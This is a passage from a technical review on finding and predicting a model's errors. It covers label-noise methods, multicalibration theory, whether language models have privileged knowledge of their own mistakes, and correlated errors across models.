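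Software can also search for wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning, which flags labels that conflict with the predictions of a model that wasn't trained on them. This reduced the number of labels people had to check, but they still had to review the flagged ones because only 51% of those turned out to be wrong.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding wrong labels even after a network has memorised them. For each training example, the method computes the gradient, which is the change in the network's weights that training on the example would produce, and keeps its pattern but not its size. A cat labelled as a dog has a pattern unlike that of correctly labelled dogs. The method flags a label if changing it to the most similar other class produces a better fit.

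On versions of CIFAR-10 with about 8% to 58% wrong labels, the number of labels that Li and colleagues' method flagged in a fully trained network was 54% to 96% of the number that were actually wrong, and at least 93% of its flags were correct. Confident learning found more of the wrong labels but raised more false alarms and required training four more models. Li and colleagues' method mostly missed labels that are easy to confuse. In one dataset of human labels, it found 54% of mix-ups between unrelated classes but only 28% of those between similar ones, so it works worst on ambiguous inputs, where human mistakes are most common.

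These methods are better suited to cleaning an answer key than the error labels. Li and colleagues compare each example with the average pattern for its recorded class. In the running example, 69% of the answers recorded as wrong are really right, so the average for "wrong" would mostly describe right answers.

When a task's answers can be computed, a program can replace the grader. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses generated problems such as multiplying matrices, predicting a program's output and translating DNA strands into their complements. A program calculates the one correct answer and checks each item in the model's output against it. Errors were very common, averaging 32% of items in the code task and 62% in the DNA task.

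Across more than 50 models, confidence scores often ranked the items within a single output little better than chance, with AUROCs mostly between 0.45 and 0.7. So poor grading cannot fully explain why language models have trouble identifying their own errors. The exact matching used by Amit and colleagues also has a weakness. It compares items by position, so if a model skips one letter of a DNA strand, most of the letters after it count as wrong. An owner must also assume that results on artificial tasks carry over to real ones.

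When no better labels are available, it may still be possible to estimate which individual verdicts are unreliable. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, do this by training many models on plausible clean versions of the data:

1. From the assumed noise rates, calculate the chance that each recorded label is wrong.
2. Flip labels at random with those chances, and keep the result only if the share flipped is close to what the noise rates predict.
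3. Train a model on this version of the data, and repeat with new random flips.
4. For each example, count how often a model's prediction disagrees with the label in its own version of the data. Nagaraj and colleagues call this share the example's ambiguity.

They tested the method on five clinical datasets by deliberately hiding some of the positive outcomes. On a dataset for predicting deaths, an ordinary logistic regression had a true error rate of 33.2% when 40% of the positive outcomes were hidden. An established correction for label noise lowered this to 19.4%. But with or without the correction, checking the prediction against the noisy label gave the wrong answer about whether it was right for 19.5% of patients. A method can therefore improve a model's average performance without showing which predictions to trust.

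Using ambiguity helped with this second problem. When 20% of the positive labels in a dataset on shock were wrong, a model that abstained on the most ambiguous 40% of patients made fewer errors on the rest than one that abstained based on ordinary confidence. In a test where 40% were wrong, dropping the most ambiguous fifth of the training data lowered the error rate on new patients.

The method has much less information to work with when errors are rare. In the running example, each recorded error has a 69% chance of being false, and the noise rates alone don't show which ones are more likely to be false. A plausible clean version of the labels would therefore contain about 100 errors, which is the correct number, but only about 28 would be real. Nagaraj and colleagues also assume that the noise rates are known. If the owner estimated the false-mark rate at 3%, the method could not run,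 because that rate implies almost 300 false marks and only 288 errors were recorded.

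## Whether a well-trained model can have predictable errors

Even with plentiful and correct labels, an error predictor may have nothing to learn. If training has already taught the base model everything the data can teach it, perhaps no pattern remains that separates its wrong answers from its right ones. The argument has four steps:

1. A model that outputs probabilities also implies how large its loss should be on each input.
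2. If a second predictor forecasts the loss better, it must have found inputs on which those probabilities are off.
3. The developer can use that finding to correct the model.
4. Once the developer has made every such correction, an error predictor has nothing left to find.

Gollakota and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. The theorem is sound, but it compares a second predictor with the model's own estimate of its loss, so it rules out less than the informal argument suggests.

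### The loss that a model's probabilities imply

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 90% chance of recovery. Let p be this probability, and let y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. The squared loss (y − p)² is 0.01 for a patient who recovers and 0.81 for one who does not. If the 90% is right, the average loss will be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Gollakota and colleagues call this figure the self-entropy estimate, and computing it requires no labels or extra training. For squared loss it equals H(p) = p(1 − p).

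Suppose 900 of the 1,000 patients recover, so the model is calibrated. However, 200 of the 1,000 have a medical history that lowers their chance of recovery to 70%, and the other 800 have a 95% chance. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses a similar case to show why calibration over a whole population may not be enough.

The gap between the actual loss and the self-estimate has a simple form. Because y is either 0 or 1, the loss ℓ(y, p) equals ℓ(0, p) + y × [ℓ(1, p) − ℓ(0, p)]. The self-estimate is the same expression with p in place of y. Subtracting one from the other gives

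actual loss − self-estimate = (y − p) × [ℓ(1, p) − ℓ(0, p)] = (y − p)H′(p).

For squared loss, the bracket is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is H′(p), the slope of H. The bracket equals the slope for every proper loss, meaning a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the true probability. At p = 0.9 the slope is −0.8, which gives the following averages.

| Patients | Share who recover | Self-estimate | (y − p)H′(p) | Actual loss |
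|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with the history | 70% | 0.09 | −0.20 × −0.8 = 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 800 others | 95% | 0.09 | 0.05 × −0.8 = −0.04 | 0.05 |

The self-estimate is therefore wrong on average for a group only if the stated probabilities are wrong there too.

### Why a better loss forecast reveals miscalibration

Gollakota and colleagues define the advantage of a loss predictor as the squared error of the self-estimate minus the squared error of the predictor's own forecast. Let δ be the amount by which the predictor's forecast differs from the self-estimate. Expanding the squares and using the formula for the gap gives

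advantage = 2 × average of δH′(p)(y − p) − average of δ².

If the advantage is α, the average of δH′(p)(y − p) is at least α/2. This average would be zero if the model's probabilities were right for every kind of input that the predictor can tell apart. So if a predictor has a positive advantage, the model is miscalibrated on some of those kinds of input. In the example, a predictor that uses the medical history would forecast losses of 0.25 and 0.05, so δ is 0.16 for 20% of patients and −0.04 for the rest. Its advantage is 0.0064.

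The converse follows from the same formula. If the average of δH′(p)(y − p) is β for some δ between −1 and 1, then adding βδ to the self-estimate gives a loss predictor with an advantage of at least 2β² − β² = β².

Gollakota and colleagues state the result in terms of multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced as a protection against discrimination. It requires a model to be calibrated within every subgroup that a given class of tests can pick out. A test c gives each input a weight between −1 and 1, and the multicalibration error is the largest average of c × (y − p), ignoring its sign, that any test in the class produces. A test that gives weight 1 to the patients with the medical history and 0 to the others produces 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The theorem is

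½ × best advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(best advantage).

The tests are the functions δH′(p) that the available loss predictors can produce, and the right-hand side also includes blends of those predictors with the self-estimate. The limits are far apart when the values are small. For example, a multicalibration error of 0.1 guarantees an advantage of only 0.01.

The miscalibration a loss predictor can find depends on the information it has. A predictor given only the model's prediction can detect only failures of ordinary calibration. It finds none in the example, because the model predicts a 90% chance of recovery for every patient and 90% of them recover. A predictor that is also given the input can detect failures of multicalibration. If it also has a representation of the input, such as the model's activations, the multicalibration tests can use that too, which makes it harder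 for the model to pass them all.

Once someone has found the miscalibrated group, correcting the model is easy. Changing the two groups' probabilities to 70% and 95% lowers the average squared loss from 0.09 to 0.08. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves that when a model's multicalibration error is m, a simple patch can always lower its squared loss by at least m². *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* shows that a multicalibrated predictor needs to be only slightly more complex than a description of the groups, if the groups are large.

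### The blind spot at one half

Predicting the loss can miss some miscalibration entirely. At p = 1/2 the slope H′(p) is zero, and the squared loss is 1/4 whatever the outcome. A model that gives every patient a 50% chance of recovery when all of them recover is badly miscalibrated, but its estimate of its own loss is exactly right, so no loss predictor can improve on it. Near 1/2 the effect of miscalibration is still small. At p = 0.6 the slope is −0.2, so an error in the probability changes the expected loss by only a quarter as much as it would at p = 0.9. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses that miss different errors. Log loss would not help, since it is also the same for both outcomes at 1/2.

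Plain right/wrong errors do not have this problem. If the model answers "will recover" whenever p is above 1/2, its implied chance of error is 1 − p and the actual error is 1 − y. The actual error minus the implied chance is −(y − p), which is not scaled by any factor that depends on p.

Gollakota and colleagues also cover models that output an answer without a probability. They assume that no consistent swap of answers, such as replacing every "cat" with "dog", would improve the results. The implied chance of error for each answer is then how often the model is wrong when it gives that answer.

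### Whether training makes the corrections

To test the theorem, Gollakota and colleagues trained six kinds of base model on two tables of customer data, one about credit card defaults and one about bank marketing. Four kinds of loss predictor then used the customer's features and the model's prediction to forecast the squared loss. The loss predictors had a larger advantage over base models whose worst subgroup had a higher calibration error. The advantage was largest for naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, it was negligible even within subgroups.

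In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) studied the same question by trying to correct models' errors. They applied two multicalibration algorithms to models for tabular, image and text data, and measured the calibration error in the worst-calibrated of 10 to 20 groups per dataset. The table shows the better algorithm's result in each case.

| Base model and data | Error rate before | Error rate after | Worst-group calibration error before | Worst-group calibration error after |
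|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical survey | 13.6% | 13.6% | 0.086 | 0.076 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 28.6% | 16.5% | 0.287 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 8.5% | 8.5% | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 13.3% | 15.2% | 0.094 | 0.047 |

The difference for the neural network on the medical survey is within the variation between runs. For networks on images and text, correction often cut the worst-group error by half or more. The largest improvement, from 0.07 to 0.02, was for a transformer that misclassified about 3% of tissue images. On the product reviews, correction raised the error rate, partly because the algorithm needs data that the base model has not trained on. On the online comments, isotonic regression, which ignores the groups, lowered the worst-group error to 0.032, more than either multicalibration algorithm did.

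Rabanser and Papernot trained small networks to predict, from an image classifier's features, whether its answer was right or wrong. On CIFAR-100 and photographs of cars, the advantage grew considerably as the classifier trained, even with temperature scaling. With an ensemble of five classifiers, it barely grew on any dataset. It also stayed almost flat on CIFAR-10 for every method. Rabanser and Papernot take this as a sign that the classifier's confidence already captures most of the available signal. But errors are uncommon on CIFAR-10. Han and Zhang's ResNet50 was wrong on 3.0% of the images, and at that rate even a perfect error predictor would have an advantage of only about 0.03 over a constant self-estimate.

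Theory also gives a reason to expect training to make many of the corrections. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) considers a network of n nodes with the lowest possible squared loss for its size. If a small network of k nodes could pick out inputs on which the n-node network is miscalibrated, joining the two would give a network of roughly n + k nodes with a lower loss. But the best possible loss always lies between 0 and 1, so for most values of n, adding k nodes cannot lower it by much. For all but (k + 2)/α values of n, the best network therefore has a multicalibration error of at most √α against tests by k-node networks.

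With k = 100 and α = 0.01, the error is at most 0.1 at all but 10,200 network sizes. Lowering the error limit to 0.01 allows about a million exceptions, so the guarantee is of little use for networks with fewer nodes than that. The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss on the true distribution, so it does not cover gradient descent or limited data.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to language models. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% probability on each question in a set, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from them would lower the training loss, and pretraining should produce such an easy improvement. But the model can make the shift only if it can predict, before writing the first word, how its answers will be distributed.

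To test this, they sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, models with only pretraining were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Models with further training as assistants were often miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. Such training often uses human preferences or other rewards instead of a proper loss, so the argument for calibration doesn't apply. Models with only pretraining also became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned before answering, because the most common answer was usually right but made up only a modest share of the samples. Many deployed language models have had reward-based training and reason before they answer, so they meet neither of the conditions that favour calibration.

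Models in commercial use also make errors that can be corrected. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that fits decision trees to a model's inputs and current predictions, corrects the predictions, and repeats until the loss on held-out data stops falling. At Meta, it improved the log loss of 88.7% of 120 production models. In live tests, it beat Platt scaling, a standard correction that ignores subgroups, for 24 of 27 models. The median fall in log loss was small, at 1.4%, so most of these models were already close to fully corrected.

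### Where the argument does not apply

An error predictor can succeed against a fully corrected model if it has information that the model lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a network that screens X-rays after training on images from several hospitals. One of those hospitals may also have the patient's history and the doctor's observations. Even if the network is multicalibrated for every pattern in the images, it may be miscalibrated for patients with a particular history. (An extra output that predicts the loss from the network's own features has no such information, so by the end of training it should add little.)

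Greater computing power has a similar effect. Hansen and colleagues point out that nearly any imperfect model is miscalibrated on the inputs it gets wrong, but that this group of inputs may be as complex as the model itself. Tests much simpler than the model may therefore be unable to identify it. For example, a small network that multiplies large numbers might pass every test another small network could run, even though a calculator would find all its errors.

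The argument also depends on someone correcting the model. A clinic that buys a frozen model cannot retrain it, and the clinic's patients may differ from those in the training data. An error predictor trained on the clinic's own cases can then find miscalibration. The clinic could use the predictor to adjust the model's probabilities as well as to flag errors, and the model and predictor together would then be the corrected model.

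Finally, the miscalibration may exist even if nobody has enough labels to find it. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reducing a model's multicalibration error to ε takes about 1/ε³ labelled examples in the worst case, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.01 takes a million labels instead of 10,000. The 1/ε³ rate applies when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks. For a fixed set of groups, 1/ε² is enough. A shortage of labels also limits an error predictor, so a model can have errors that are predictable in principle before anyone has enough labels to predict them.

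### Errors that a corrected model can still predict

The theorem shows only that a second predictor cannot forecast a fully corrected model's loss better than the model's own probabilities do. The model's errors can still be predictable from those probabilities. In the example, the corrected model still answers "will recover" for all 1,000 patients and is still wrong about 100 of them. But its confidence is now 70% for a group that contains 60 of the errors and 95% for a group that contains the other 40. The AUROC of the model's confidence has risen from 0.5 to 0.72 because the confidence now reflects the information that the second predictor used to predict errors.

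This also explains why a model might give an answer even when its own predicted chance of error is high. A 30% chance of error is high for this model, but the opposite answer would have a 70% chance of error.

When there are only two possible answers, correcting a model limits how precise an error predictor can be. If more than half of the answers in a group were wrong, the model could switch each one and get most of them right. A fully corrected model has no such group that the tests can pick out, so flags based on those tests have a precision of at most 50%. Catching all 100 errors in a set of 10,000 answers would then take at least 200 flags.

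This limit disappears when many answers are possible, as with most questions people ask a language model. Knowing that Sydney is not the capital of Australia is not enough to work out that Canberra is. A corrected model could give its best guess on each of a group of hard questions, assign each guess a 20% chance of being right, and be wrong on 80% of them.

### How a small tolerance can hide rare errors

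An audit cannot require an advantage of exactly zero, so it needs a tolerance. A tolerance that sounds strict can be useless when errors are rare. Suppose a base model is wrong on 1% of its answers and gives no confidence, so that its self-estimate is a constant 1%. The squared error of that estimate is

0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099.

A perfect error predictor has a squared error of zero, so its advantage is 0.0099. An audit that ignores advantages below 0.01 would therefore pass the model even if all its errors were predictable. At an error rate of 50%, a perfect predictor would have an advantage of 0.25.

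An audit for multicalibration can fail in the same way. The group of all wrong answers makes up 1% of the total, and the stated chance of error for that group is off by 0.99, so the multicalibration error is 0.0099. A test that also gives every right answer a weight of −1 would reach 0.0198. Useful error predictors fall even further below the tolerance. The informative predictor described earlier gives a 30% chance of error to 200 of 10,000 answers, which include 60 of the 100 errors, but its advantage is only 0.0017.

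A small advantage does not guarantee a good ranking either. Rabanser and Papernot derive a bound on the accuracy lost through poor ranking, √(2 × best advantage), but it fails when few questions are answered. Suppose a model assigns a 0.9% chance of error to each of its 100 wrong answers and 1% to each of the other 9,900. The best advantage is about 0.0099, so the bound is 0.14. But if the model answers only the 1% of questions on which it is most confident, all 100 answers are wrong, whereas the best ranking would select 100 questions it gets right.

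A model can improve substantially with little change in its squared error. For one of Meta's models, correction raised the area under the precision-recall curve by a third, from 0.182 to 0.243, but lowered the Brier score, a measure of squared error, only from 0.0117 to 0.0116. A Brier score that low suggests that the model predicts a rare event.

Tax and colleagues separate the size of a miscalibration from the statistical evidence for it by dividing the discrepancy in each group by the standard deviation expected from chance. In the group of 200 answers, a constant self-estimate of 1% implies 2 errors, with a standard deviation of 1.4, but 60 answers are wrong. Averaged over all 10,000 answers, the discrepancy is only 0.0058, but the error count is 41 standard deviations above the expected count. The discrepancy would be easy to detect if all 10,000 answers had labels. With labels for only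 200 answers chosen at random, about four would come from this group, and probably one or two of those would be wrong. A search over many possible groups could easily find a cluster that small by chance.

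## Whether a model knows its own errors better than another model does

A second predictor can find errors in a fully corrected model only if it has information or computing power that the model lacked. The model may in turn have privileged self-knowledge, which is information about its own correctness that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. If language models have a lot of it, their own judgements or activations are the best place to look for their errors. If they have little, any capable model can predict their errors, and one error predictor can serve many base models.

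### Self-knowledge and knowledge of the subject

A model that has learned that Ottawa is the capital of Canada can use this knowledge of the subject to recognize "Toronto" as a wrong answer, no matter who gave it. Self-knowledge, by contrast, would be something like a sign in the model's activations that it is failing to recall a fact and is about to guess.

To test whether a model has special knowledge of itself, researchers compare it with another model doing the same task. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) counts a model's knowledge of a fact about itself as introspection if a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not report that fact. The paper suggests that models might introspect by self-simulation, which means working out internally what they would answer and then reporting some property of that answer, such as whether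 it is an even number. Self-simulation is little help in detecting errors, because a model that correctly predicts it will name Toronto as the capital of Canada still needs to know the real capital to see that the answer is wrong.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter criterion from Song and colleagues, which requires a model to be more reliable about itself than any process a third party could use with the same resources. An owner choosing an error predictor wants to know roughly whether the model meets this criterion.

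### Asking the model

Kadavath and colleagues introduced the two methods that most later work builds on, P(True) and P(IK). P(True) is the probability a model gives to one of its own answers being true. Without worked examples, it was usually close to 50%. It became more informative when the prompt also contained five answers the model had sampled for the same question, though this helped less with long answers. Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately than their own.

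For P(IK), the estimate made from the question alone, a 52-billion-parameter model trained on trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on a task of completing passages from stories. Its estimates also responded to context. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing, which rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer. (An outside observer who saw the article could have drawn the same conclusion.)

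Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measured more than question difficulty by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training data. Only A answered 650 of the test questions correctly, and only B answered another 826 correctly. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the first group and 0.408 on the second, while B's was 0.409 and 0.477. Each model rated its chances slightly higher, on average, on the questions that it alone answered correctly.

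### Training models to predict each other's errors

Xiao and colleagues ran a larger comparison on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own correctness and each other's, either from the question and answer together or from the question alone. Hiding the answer prevents the predictor from checking it, so subject knowledge matters less.

With the answer hidden, Llama predicted whether it would answer MMLU questions correctly with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen made the same predictions about Llama with 78.2% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that models have little self-knowledge, but Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been about as accurate. The AUROCs, 0.747 for Llama and 0.753 for Qwen, are better evidence. They indicate that both models had learned something about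 Llama's errors, and about the same amount.

A single comparison of this kind can mislead if one model is a better predictor in general. Averaging the advantage of self-prediction across the two models in a pair removes this effect. The table shows this average for Kadavath and colleagues' two models on trivia and for three of Xiao and colleagues' pairs on MMLU.

| Models A and B | A on A | B on A | B on B | A on B | Average advantage of self-prediction |
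|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer hidden** | | | | | |
| Two 12B models | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.846 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama3-70B | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.753 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.703 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.714 | +0.005 |
| **Answer shown** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama3-70B | 0.838 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.875 | −0.017 |
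| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B | 0.791 | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.804 | −0.014 |

With the answer hidden, self-prediction does very slightly better in all four pairs. Xiao and colleagues report two AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B predicting its own errors, 0.730 and 0.719, so differences of 0.01 may be due to chance. With the answer shown, self-prediction does slightly worse. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's errors much better than Llama did (0.875 against 0.788), which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects.

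They found the same without any training. When five smaller models judged their own and each other's answers, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, with AUROCs ranging from 0.794 on its own answers to 0.844.

### One predictor for many models

If a model is little better than another model at predicting its own errors, an error predictor can learn from the graded answers of many models at once. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded MMLU answers of eight models, each labeled with the name of the model that gave it. They compared it with copies of Qwen3-8B trained on the graded answers of a single model.

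| Base model | AUROC, trained on its record alone | AUROC, trained on eight models | Calibration error, trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.023 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 | 0.021 |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B (not among the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.029 |

The single-model predictor in the third row is Qwen3-8B trained to predict itself, and it did worse than the version trained on eight models. For Llama3-70B, the shared predictor had an AUROC of 0.849 and a calibration error of 0.025, while Llama's own P(True) had an AUROC of 0.584. This comparison is unfair because Llama had no training for the task. After training on its own record, Llama reached an AUROC of 0.788.

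The shared predictor also trained on about eight times as many labelled answers as each single-model predictor, which may explain much of its lead. It made little use of the differences between models. In a version that was given only the question and the chosen option, leaving out the base model's name during training lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, though accuracy fell by 2.6 points. The predictor seems to work mainly by estimating whether an answer is right, regardless of which model gave it.

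The predictor trained on MMLU transferred less well to new kinds of question than to new models. On TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895), but its calibration error was 0.105 compared with 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 graded answers, reduced its calibration error to 0.031.

Xiao and colleagues also used the predictor to decide which of Llama3-70B's answers to withhold. At a selective risk of 5%, it allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama's own untrained confidence and 10.8% more than the single-model predictor.

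### How agreement between models can hide self-knowledge

Ashuach and colleagues argue that such comparisons can miss self-knowledge because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. In their experiments, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions.

Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, 100 of them in common, so they are both right or both wrong on 80% of the questions. Suppose a probe on the second model's activations detects exactly when that model will fail, and nothing else. If we use this probe to predict the first model's errors, it catches 100 of the 200 and raises 100 false alarms, for an AUROC of 0.69. The probe looks like a fair predictor of the first model's errors, even though it has no information specific to that model. Its AUROC could easily match that of a probe on the first model's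 own activations that detects real but weak self-knowledge.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested their probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They trained the probes on all questions, using activations from before the model answered. The base models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the questions came from three factual datasets and two mathematical ones.

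On the full factual datasets, only Gemma's own probe clearly outperformed the best outside probe. On the disputed factual questions, each model's own probe did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. When Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter model as a source of outside probes, the lead was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC and remained statistically significant in seven of the nine. The lead was close to zero in early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that the signal comes from recalling facts.

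Ashuach and colleagues found no such advantage in mathematics. On questions from the MATH benchmark where the models disagreed, the outside probes were ahead by 0.004 to 0.011. The paper suggests that the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which any model can represent, whereas each model memorises different facts. On the other mathematical dataset, outside probes were often well ahead, but each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

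These results are good evidence that models have some self-knowledge about facts, but only a little. The reported leads imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on disputed factual questions. The test also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. In the example above, the second model's probe would flag exactly the disputed questions that the first model got right, so its AUROC on them would be zero. Outside probes may therefore trail partly because signals about their own model mislead them. An owner who needs predictions for all questions, not just disputed ones, would gain little from using the base model's own activations.

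Much of what probes detect before a model answers can also be detected from the question alone. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, likewise conclude that, after controlling for cues in the question, self-awareness contributes much less to error prediction than earlier work reported. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes on a model's activations predicted how hard people find a question (rank correlation 0.83 to 0.87) better than how often the model itself succeeds (0.40 to 0.64).

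### When a model checks its own answers

When a model checks an answer it can see, it may be worse at finding its own errors than other models' errors, because whatever led it to a wrong answer can also make that answer look right. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Even after adjusting for how readily each model accepted answers in general and how convincing each model's errors were, every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers.

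Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured the benefit of checking as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. The benefit was smallest when models checked themselves and largest when the checker came from a different model family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted.

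The recent reasoning models in the study gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of solutions from two older model families. If so, the errors left in the reasoning models' solutions are the ones they can't detect.

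A different model can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

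Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make a mistake together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5% of the time if the weaker model shares all of the better model's errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested models on true and false claims, using a probe to read each model's verdict. With one type of probe, they found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Yet pairs from different families accepted the same false claim almost as often as pairs from the same family (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type of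 probe, pairs from different families did so slightly more often than pairs from the same family.

Choosing a different family could matter more when errors are rare. If both models have error rate p, the formula implies that they share a fraction p + ρ(1 − p) of their errors:

| Error rate of each model | Errors shared if independent | Errors shared if ρ = 0.26 | Errors shared if ρ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
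| 20% | 20% | 41% | 49% |
| 1% | 1% | 27% | 37% |

Suppose two models answer the same 10,000 yes-or-no questions, each gets 100 wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.26. They share 27 errors and disagree on 146 questions. Flagging every disagreement catches 73% of the base model's errors with 50% precision, compared with 15% precision for the predictor with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. But Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations where errors were common, and nobody knows whether they stay as low when only a few errors remain.

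### Explaining behaviour and predicting errors

The strongest recent evidence for self-knowledge concerns behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other models then predicted each model's answer about a similar patient who differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score was the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations provided. For example, raising accuracy from 80% to 86% would score 30%, or 6 of the 20 possible percentage points.

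Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. Depending on the family, the models' own explanations scored 30.2% to 35.9% and the substitutes 28.0% to 33.2%. The difference was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and it was statistically significant for all five families. Substitutes therefore provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

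The substitutes came from models that had not seen the first model's other answers. When both sides have the same information, the evidence is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that models trained on their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data, but three later studies found no such advantage:

- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on data about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.
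- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behaviour. An outside model with the same record predicted them better than they predicted themselves (an average correlation of 0.28 against 0.19).
- *The Quine Test* (2026) had models and outside observers write descriptions of the models from the same 90 recorded choices. The two kinds of description captured the models' choices about equally well, with scores of 0.781 and 0.771.

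Even if a model were clearly better than another model at predicting its own behaviour, that advantage would not carry over to predicting its errors. For example, a model might diagnose heart disease from age alone and output that rule as its explanation. An observer could use the rule to predict every diagnosis, but would still need to know which patients have the disease to identify the wrong ones.

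In these experiments, models appear to have some information about which facts they will fail to recall, and outside models can't fully recover it. This supports Ashuach and colleagues on the theoretical question. But the information helps less in predicting errors than knowledge of the subject or a long record of graded answers, which supports Xiao and colleagues on the practical question.

### What a test on rare errors would need

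All of this evidence comes from models that were often wrong. Xiao and colleagues' two largest base models had error rates of 16.5% and 21.7%. Ashuach and colleagues' models must have been wrong about 10% of the time or more on average, because two models that disagree on 20% of questions must have error rates that add up to at least 20%.

At an error rate of 1%, the advantage could shift toward either self-prediction or prediction by another model. If the remaining errors fall on questions that are hard for every model, an outside predictor would be at no disadvantage. If they are specific to one model, such as errors caused by a fact it didn't retain, other models' records would be of little use, and self-knowledge might be the only warning. The first step is therefore to measure how many of a model's rare errors other models of similar accuracy also make.

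A fair comparison would give the model and the outside predictor the same graded answers and hide the answer being judged in at least one version. It should report recall at a low false-alarm rate rather than accuracy. It would also need many questions, because two models that are each wrong 1% of the time disagree on at most 2% of them. Ashuach and colleagues had 1,588 disputed questions in their smallest comparison on TriviaQA, and collecting that many would take at least 79,400 questions. Recalibration would be harder too, since the 700 answers that Xiao and colleagues used for it would contain about seven errors at that error rate.

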